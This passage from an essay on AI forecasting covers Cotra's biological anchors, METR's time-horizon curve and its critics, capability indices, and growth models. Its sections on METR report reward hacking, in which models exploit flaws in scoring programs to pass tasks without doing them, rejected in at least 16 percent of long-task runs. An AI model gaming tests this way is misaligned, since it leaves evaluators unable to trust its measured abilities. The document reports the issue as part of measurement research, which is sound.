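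Yudkowsky expected more changes of that size. In Moravec's time, programmers mostly wrote AI programs by hand, so few people would have thought to include the computation needed for an enormous training run. Cotra included it but assumed that developers would keep training networks roughly as they did in 2020. Yudkowsky thought that if human-level AI was really 30 years away, somebody would find a way to build it with less computation before then.

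He also distrusted the answer because Cotra's median, which he rounded to 2050, was 30 years after her report. Charles Platt had said that AI forecasters always choose that interval. The match is a reason to check her assumptions for hidden judgment, but a correct method would also give an answer of 30 years at some point.

One of Yudkowsky's own predictions turned out badly. He suspected that progress from simply enlarging GPT-3 would level off at about the abilities he imagined GPT-4 would have. AI systems improved far beyond GPT-4, although partly through new training methods that his prediction had excluded.

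Carl Shulman replied in the comments that compute deserved the most attention because it had changed the most. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by only a few. He therefore thought forecasters should expect an unusually high chance of a breakthrough each year while compute was growing so fast, and a lower chance once that growth slowed. He also thought Moravec's method looked rather good. Capable AI was years behind Moravec's schedule, but the boom had come at roughly the amounts of computing power Moravec had considered necessary.

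Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that algorithms can keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant, since the same people keep making discoveries. She asked whether any amount of computing could make a 1960s-style chatbot as good as GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point.

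Paul Christiano partly reconciled these views with data from chess. In his comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with one from about twenty years later. The newer algorithm could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computing, while newer hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for matching the 1995 standard. But the old algorithm could not reach the 2015 standard on any realistic computer, so software mattered more for that. A fiftyfold gain in twenty years means halving the compute every 3.5 years, slightly slower than Cotra assumed. The gain looks that small only because it is measured on a task the old program could already do.

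Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky had called biological forecasts a failure without comparing them with anything else. He thought they had done fairly well for long-range AI forecasts. Such a comparison matters because a forecaster who rejects every method still has to decide how soon to prepare.

### Does a brain's worth of computing give a brain's abilities?

Yudkowsky's most general argument was an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computing comparison more convincing only because they know less about it.

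Alexander illustrated the same worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and concludes that people will do the same when shipbuilders can make a ship as large as the moon.

The comparison with the moon is a little unfair, because the moon's size does nothing to move it, while brains produce intelligence by processing information. The brain therefore shows that its amount of computing is enough for human intelligence with the right arrangement. It does not show how hard that arrangement is to find, or whether another would need much less computing. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a LessWrong post, uses the example of flight to argue that evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even when much simpler ones would work almost as well for human purposes.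 The brain's complexity is therefore little evidence that AI must be hard to build.

Events support both halves of this. Supercomputers had already passed Moravec's threshold without producing human-level AI. GPT-4 used more training compute than the 10^24 operations of Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the anchor. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but made mistakes that a child would not. Matching the brain's computing did not produce the brain's mix of abilities. But the systems that could finally write, program and converse came from developers who used computing on that scale, as Moravec and Shulman would have expected.

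### How Cotra's forecast turned out

By 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked for the mistake in her original forecast. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared Cotra's assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, with data and projections from Epoch AI.

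The important quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved about 3.0-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, and training compute grew 3.6-fold a year instead of the roughly 2.8-fold implied by their figures. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

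The gap compounds quickly. After six years, effective compute would be about 700 times as high as they had expected. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to 10^35. At a constant growth rate, that takes

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the dates are 2042 and 2032. The first is earlier than Cotra's median because she expected growth to slow later in the century. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. The simplified equations above give almost the same answer. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, the budget covers the medium-horizon anchor after about ten years instead of 20. Epoch AI's latest estimate of fivefold growth in training compute would shorten the wait further.

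Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower algorithmic progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimize for it directly, whereas they could for an image-recognition test.

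Later research showed that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so less progress remained to be made there than on the most advanced models, where researchers still had many improvements to find. The chess comparison had suggested a similar problem. Even without her adjustment, AlexNet's 16-month halving time would have implied only 1.7-fold progress a year.

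Some critics had come close to identifying the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that Cotra's conclusion depended on Moore's law, but also noticed that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that she had treated key growth rates as fixed numbers. If she had given them ranges, as she did for the anchors, her model would have shown a higher chance of transformative AI arriving early. Instead, it showed less than a 10 percent chance of arrival by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely.

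Alexander found that the extreme anchors, which had attracted the most ridicule, roughly canceled out, and that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changed the result. He concluded that Cotra's approach had worked well apart from one bad number, which he found encouraging for forecasting.

One LessWrong writer replied that Yudkowsky's point about method still stood. Rough estimates work when every guess is reasonable, because the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two in random directions typically give a result that is off by less than a factor of five. But averaging doesn't help when the guesses have nothing to do with the answer. The writer thought the evolution anchor was one of these guesses, because the computing done by nematodes had no bearing on how people evolved. The writer also thought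 Cotra's willingness to include it cast doubt on the rest.

The same writer argued that the kind of change Yudkowsky expected had already happened. Starting in 2024, developers made models much better by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses extra computing after training. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities had been rising by 6 points a year for models without this ability, and the leading models have gained 14 points a year since it was introduced. Cotra's model did not allow for such a change. Alexander considered it too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted, and a commenter noted that long reasoning soon becomes expensive.

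Alexander has the better case on the structure of the model, since correcting its growth rates brings its forecast close to current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, so the model could match it in 2026 and still be wrong about 2030. Nobody can yet say whether 10^35 operations was a good threshold. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late and that knowledge was the factor where an error would matter most, but he had not given a better way to calculate the date.

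Effective compute is also not always well defined. To say that a new algorithm is ten times as efficient as an old one, researchers must find how much compute the old one would need to achieve the same result. If the old one could not achieve it at all, as in Christiano's chess example, the figure has no clear meaning. Effective compute is a useful summary over a few years, but a forecaster who uses it over twelve orders of magnitude has to assume that future methods will differ from present ones only in efficiency.

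### School ages on a chart

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known chart of effective compute for his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The chart has a logarithmic vertical axis and extends the trend to 2028. Aschenbrenner expected training compute and algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold annual increase. That is close to the 10.7-fold growth in Alexander's retrospective.

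Aschenbrenner added school ages along the side of the chart. GPT-2, from 2019, is at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary school pupil, and GPT-4 at that of a smart high school student. The next label, with a question mark, is an automated AI researcher or engineer, which the line reaches around 2027. He wrote that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

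Kurzweil had similarly labeled his chart of computing power per dollar with the brains of an insect, a mouse, a human and all of humanity. His labels marked estimates of how much computing each brain does, and he left readers to infer what a computer with that much power could do. Aschenbrenner's labels describe ability directly. The first three are rough observations, because he had seen what the three GPT models could do, but the fourth is a prediction. The straight line supports the forecast of effective compute, but it doesn't show that an AI researcher should be about as far above a high school student as the student is above a young child.

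Even the first three labels depend on which abilities you compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, which would be remarkable for a high school student, but it could fail at simple counting. To justify the labels, researchers would have to give models and students of different ages the same wide range of tasks, chosen before anyone knew the results. Each model would need to perform like students of one age on most of those tasks.

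The researchers would then have to predict the level of new models from their effective compute alone, and be right several times in a row. The jump in progress when models began to reason at length suggests this would have been difficult in 2024. For the top label, they would also need evidence from research itself, such as whether a model can choose a worthwhile question and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. A scale based on how long tasks take people is easier to check than one based on school ages, because testers can time people and have models attempt the same tasks.

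## From compute to capability: the time-horizon curve and its critics, 2024 to 2026

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. It published the first version of its study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in March 2025. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe how widely the resulting graph has spread. *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that alerted people to climate change.

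### How METR builds the curve

METR starts with a set of tasks, now numbering 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so people and models face the same test.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and combines their successful times using the geometric mean, which for three people is the cube root of the product of their times. One slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average. If three people needed 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. METR had no valid timings for 29 percent of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

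Each model then attempts each task about six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test to score points without doing the task.

The next step turns these results into one number. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-curve as tasks get longer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

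Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people take to do the task, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

In this invented example, one company releases a model in January and another releases one in September. Each model makes 20 attempts at tasks of five lengths.

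| Time people take | January model | September model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 15 minutes | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 1 hour | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 4 hours | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The January model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and the September model has one of four hours. When β is 0.69, the odds of success under the formula equal h/t, which fits both columns closely. For the January model on 15-minute tasks, the odds are 60/15, or four to one, which is a success rate of 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

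Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line. In the example, the horizon quadruples in eight months, so it doubles every four months.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's first study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

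Horizons soon grew faster than forecast. METR reported in January 2026 that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months after publication, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time would give. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Also in January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and remeasured 14 models. Most of the new horizons fell within the old error ranges, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 was about 20 percent shorter. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimate as of October 2026, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

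| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, as of October 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) |

METR knows how fast time horizons are growing much more precisely than it knows any single model's horizon. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. One of the study's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

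The ranges widened because METR was running out of long tasks. When a model solves nearly everything in the set, its measured horizon depends on the few longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

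These errors affect projected dates by different amounts. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon is 3.8 doublings short of a working month. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, models would reach a working month in June 2027, three years earlier than METR first projected. The uncertainty in the doubling time gives a range of March to September 2027, while the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon gives a range of July 2026 to November 2027.

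Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors had pointed to the 2050s, also underestimated this curve. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. She knew about the trend and had raised her guess above the long-run line. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

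### Who was timed, and on what

Nathan Witkin thinks the graph is beyond repair. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the publication Transformer, he criticizes both the tasks and the timings.

The tasks are tidier than real work. A program must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgment. They involve no other people, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that change only when the model acts. METR had itself listed these differences and rated its tasks for "messiness". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

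METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. In follow-up work, it found that scores are also substantially lower when people judge a model's work as a whole than when a program checks it. This seriously limits what the horizon means, but it does not by itself show that the trend is wrong, since models could be improving just as quickly at messy tasks from a lower starting point.

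Witkin criticizes the human timings that define the graph's vertical axis. For the main group of tasks, METR recruited 140 people, mostly through its employees' professional contacts. The study used 286 successful timings for 97 tasks, or about three each. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and Witkin points out that anyone who did not expect to win the bonus for speed earned more by working slowly. The people timed were also new to the work. On a few problems from METR's own software, its regular engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

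METR answers that a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new employee, not for someone who knows the project. That would explain the engineers' speed. But it also means that a model with a two-hour horizon may save an experienced employee only a few minutes.

METR also replies that errors in the timings hardly affect the trend. If every task's measured time is too long by a factor of three, so is every horizon, and the line on the logarithmic graph moves up without becoming steeper. Witkin objects that the factor may not be the same for every task, because specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones.

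Suppose he is right, and the timings are double the true time for four-minute tasks but eight times the true time for four-hour tasks. Progress from four-minute to four-hour tasks would then be a 60-fold increase in the true horizon, or 5.9 doublings, but METR would record a 240-fold increase, or 7.9 doublings. A measured doubling time of 129 days would correspond to a true one of about 173 days. That would be a large correction, but growth would still be exponential.

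In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (November 2026) varied the timings to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guesses. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3.

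This also tests Witkin's claim that METR's intervals leave out an enormous amount of uncertainty. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, and treats the human times as exact. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by only 14 percent. The times could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

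Memorized answers are harder to rule out. About a third of the original task collection had solutions on the public internet, where models could have seen them in training. A model that remembers an answer appears more capable than it is. If newer models remember more, the trend line becomes steeper as well as higher. Reward hacking could have a similar effect, because it is most common on the hardest tasks. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that the scoring programs had passed.

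### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

In January 2026 the METR author quoted above published a list of common misreadings of time horizons. The first is that a model with a four-hour horizon can work alone for four hours. The four hours is the time a person would need for the task, and models usually finish much faster.

A manager also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because the model fails half of those near it, and some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98 percent. METR cannot say what the horizon would be at 99 percent, because measuring it would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no flaws. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99 percent, and the formula would give every model a horizon of zero.

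A model's failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, while METR's formula implied about 60 percent. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

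Time horizons differ by type of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. One author estimated that a 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. He also did not know why, in one set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether models could do it, even though expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

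He stood by the slope of the line and the attempt to extrapolate it to a working month. He was more worried about horizons of months or years, because people usually do projects of that length with colleagues and managers, and METR had no tasks that involved working with anyone.

### Three curves through much the same points

METR's straight line on a logarithmic axis fits well, with release dates accounting for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. As with Modis's squares, though, a high correlation is weak evidence of the trend's shape, and people have proposed two alternatives to the straight line.

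One is the hyperbola. METR tried it on models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. The faster growth that followed makes the idea more tempting. In a general form,

h = A / (T − t)^k

where t is now the date, T the date of infinity, and A and k constants. The doubling time is roughly 0.69 · (T − t)/k, so it shrinks by the same number of days each year until it reaches zero at T.

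Greenblatt's figures show how much such a forecast depends on k and on small differences in the measured doubling time. In the simplest hyperbola, k is 1, and a doubling time of 135 days in mid-2025 means that the time horizon becomes infinite 195 days later, in January 2026, which has already passed. If k can take any value, the doubling time's fall from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025 puts that date in early 2028. But if the 2025 figure had been 150 days, the date would be late 2029, and at 165 days it would be 2033. Greenblatt was working with only a handful of models, so an error of 15 or 30 days would not be surprising. METR's later estimate for all models since 2023 is also consistent with a single change of pace followed by steady growth.

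A better argument for an upward bend does not depend on the data. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible, the line must eventually curve upward to reach it. Unlike von Foerster's infinite population, an infinite horizon is not absurd, because it means only that no task is too long for the system. But the argument does not establish when this would happen. The METR author accepted the argument and noted that in a well-known forecasting model from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changing the assumed strength of the bend could move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

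The other rival is an S-curve, and the argument over it resembles the one between Modis and Kurzweil. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. They found that growth had passed its halfway point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that any such point was far in the future.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so their errors are in effect measured in minutes. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by 10 percent adds 256 to the total squared error. Predicting 10 minutes for a model that managed one adds only 81, although the prediction is ten times the actual figure. The last few models have the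 longest horizons, so they determine the curve. By this measure, the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the S-curve had an extra constant to adjust, and METR had not fitted its curve to minimize this error. Ge and colleagues said the comparison was not rigorous.

The paper's curve predicted that time horizons would not rise much above four and a half hours. The curve reached half its ceiling two months before GPT-5 appeared, and GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, which appeared at almost the same time as the paper, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The error range was wide, but even its lower end, 5.3 hours, was above the predicted ceiling.

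Ge and colleagues also had a more careful model, with one S-curve for a model's basic abilities and another for the long reasoning that developers introduced in 2024. A model's horizon depends on the product of the two. While both curves are in their early phase, their growth rates add. When one flattens, only the other keeps the product growing, and when both have flattened, progress stops until somebody finds a third. Kurzweil had used a succession of S-curves to explain why growth would continue, while Ge and colleagues used the same idea to explain why it might not. They acknowledged that their model assumed no new breakthrough.

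This version put the halfway point for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and stayed close to METR's line until about July. By then, METR's old tasks were too easy to show which was right. In November 2026 METR published results on longer tasks, and Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026, but a slower bend could still be under way, because the four or five months since then cover only about one doubling.

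Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, uses a joke about a "trillion pound baby" to make the general objection to extrapolation. A baby of 7.5 pounds doubles its weight in about five months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would pass a trillion pounds at age 15, after 37 doublings.

The joke shows that a good fit over a few doublings proves nothing about the thirty-seventh, but it does not show that AI progress is about to slow. We know that babies stop growing because we have seen adults, but we have no fully developed AI to compare with today's systems. The baby's later weights would also expose the forecaster's error, since most babies take the rest of their first year just to triple their birth weight. Their doubling time lengthens almost at once, whereas METR's has shortened. The forecasts that matter most here also need few doublings. From Opus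 4.6's time horizon, a working month was less than four doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours was between seven and eight.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

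Todd had also underestimated progress. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and by September they had reached 94 percent. His results are good evidence against dismissing trend lines because they feel extreme, but weaker evidence about how to forecast the next 18 months. Everyone was predicting the same boom, so a single surprise could make nearly all of them wrong together, in either direction.

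### Choosing the vertical axis

FrontierMath also shows how the choice of scale can affect a curve's shape. Its scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten eventually, however fast the models improve.

Epoch AI avoids this ceiling with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model gains more credit for doing well on hard tests, and new tests can extend the scale when old ones become too easy. The index rose by a fairly steady number of points a year until models began to reason at length, and has risen faster since. On a graph with an ordinary linear scale, it looks like a straight line or two, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upward.

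The two can describe the same progress. In an imaginary series of models, the horizon quadruples every year and each quadrupling adds ten index points. METR's formula, with β set to 0.69, gives the scores these models would get on a test of four-hour tasks.

| Year | Index | 50% time horizon | Score on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 110 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 2 | 120 | 4 hours | 50% |
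| 3 | 130 | 16 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 140 | 64 hours | 94% |

The index grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, and the test score follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that progress peaked around year 2.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same relationship in METR's real data. They estimated the models' abilities directly, without assuming that a task gets harder by an equal step each time its length doubles. When they rescaled these abilities, they got almost exactly METR's straight line. The trend is therefore exponential partly because METR measures ability in human time. The length of the tasks models can complete is multiplying, which matters to anyone who wants to know what work models can take over, but nobody has a unit of intelligence that could show whether the models' intelligence is multiplying too.

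Even in METR's units, equal steps on the graph are not always equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. They warned that there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, where nobody has data, and that the usual straight-line fit would not reveal it.

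Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of tasks than the time-horizon curve, but its scores are not tied to human time. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, two points are less than two months of progress. A single score also doesn't show differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167.

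The choice of scale became a practical question at the end of November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

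Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it comes from the loss in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely ones. Anyone with access to those predictions can calculate perplexity without hiring engineers, and can use newly written text that the model cannot have memorized. Developers can also predict a large model's perplexity before training it.

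On 4 December Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and by then at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developers reward success. This training can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a company could respect the limit while its models became more powerful.

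In the 2022 scaling formula, GPT-3 has a loss of 2.00, or a perplexity of 7.4, and the lowest possible loss is 1.69, or a perplexity of 5.4. All the progress from GPT-3 to a perfect predictor has to fit between those two levels, and the curve flattens near the bottom, so a limit in that region would also have to separate very different models by small fractions of a point. The exact figures depend on the text and on how a model divides it into fragments, so companies would have to agree on both.

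Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one of several, because a sudden improvement in prediction would still be worth knowing about.

### Away from the benchmark

All these scales depend on tests that somebody can score. METR tried to go beyond them in its November 2026 update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on tasks relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

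Two of the new tasks required judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The likely cause, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, is that reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is much harder to apply to a choice such as which research question to pursue.

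Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models tasks that its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI with horizons estimated by converting Epoch AI's index into METR's units. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

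Some of that gap may come from how the comparison was made. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another scale, and it falls in a range where METR has had trouble measuring anything. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfill, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, and Naam lists this among the objections he received. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, it can't reach 80 percent and so has no 80% horizon.

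Naam also could not include much from Anthropic, which some people think is ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Still, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, given what METR and Epoch AI found when they stopped relying on automatic scoring. Its effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by about 21 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this. If the gap does keep widening, the benchmark line will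 keep rising while the date at which models can do a month of real work moves further away.

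## Does progress speed up further progress? Growth models and measurements, 2000 to 2026

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than they did before. One possible cause is the oldest idea in this history, that better technology helps people improve technology. Good's intelligence explosion, von Foerster's population equation and Kurzweil's law all depend on some form of it. A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

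dA/dt = c · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, t is time and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) sets how much existing technology helps further progress. If φ is 1, doubling A also doubles the yearly improvement, so A keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If φ is between 0 and 1, the yearly improvement still rises, but more slowly than A, so the percentage falls. If φ is above 1, the percentage rises and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's simplest model has a φ of 1, and von Foerster's equation has a φ of about 2.

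In this example, A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 9.0 | 55 | no value |

Progress helps further progress in every column. When φ is 0.5, technology is four times as good after 20 years and improves twice as much per year as at the start, but its growth rate has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent. Evidence that AI helps researchers build better AI therefore shows only that φ is above zero, while an intelligence explosion needs φ to be above 1.

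### What economic history suggests

Economists have looked for the same feedback in the growth of the world economy. In his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they farmed. In the industrial mode, the doubling time would eventually reach 6.3 years. Hanson calculated that another change of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

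That figure comes from only two earlier changes, and it depends on how one divides the past into growth modes. Hanson also fitted a version with a separate commercial mode before the industrial one. Its last three doubling times are about 860, 58 and 15 years, so the latest two changes sped up growth about 15-fold and fourfold. Another change in that range would bring a doubling every one to four years.

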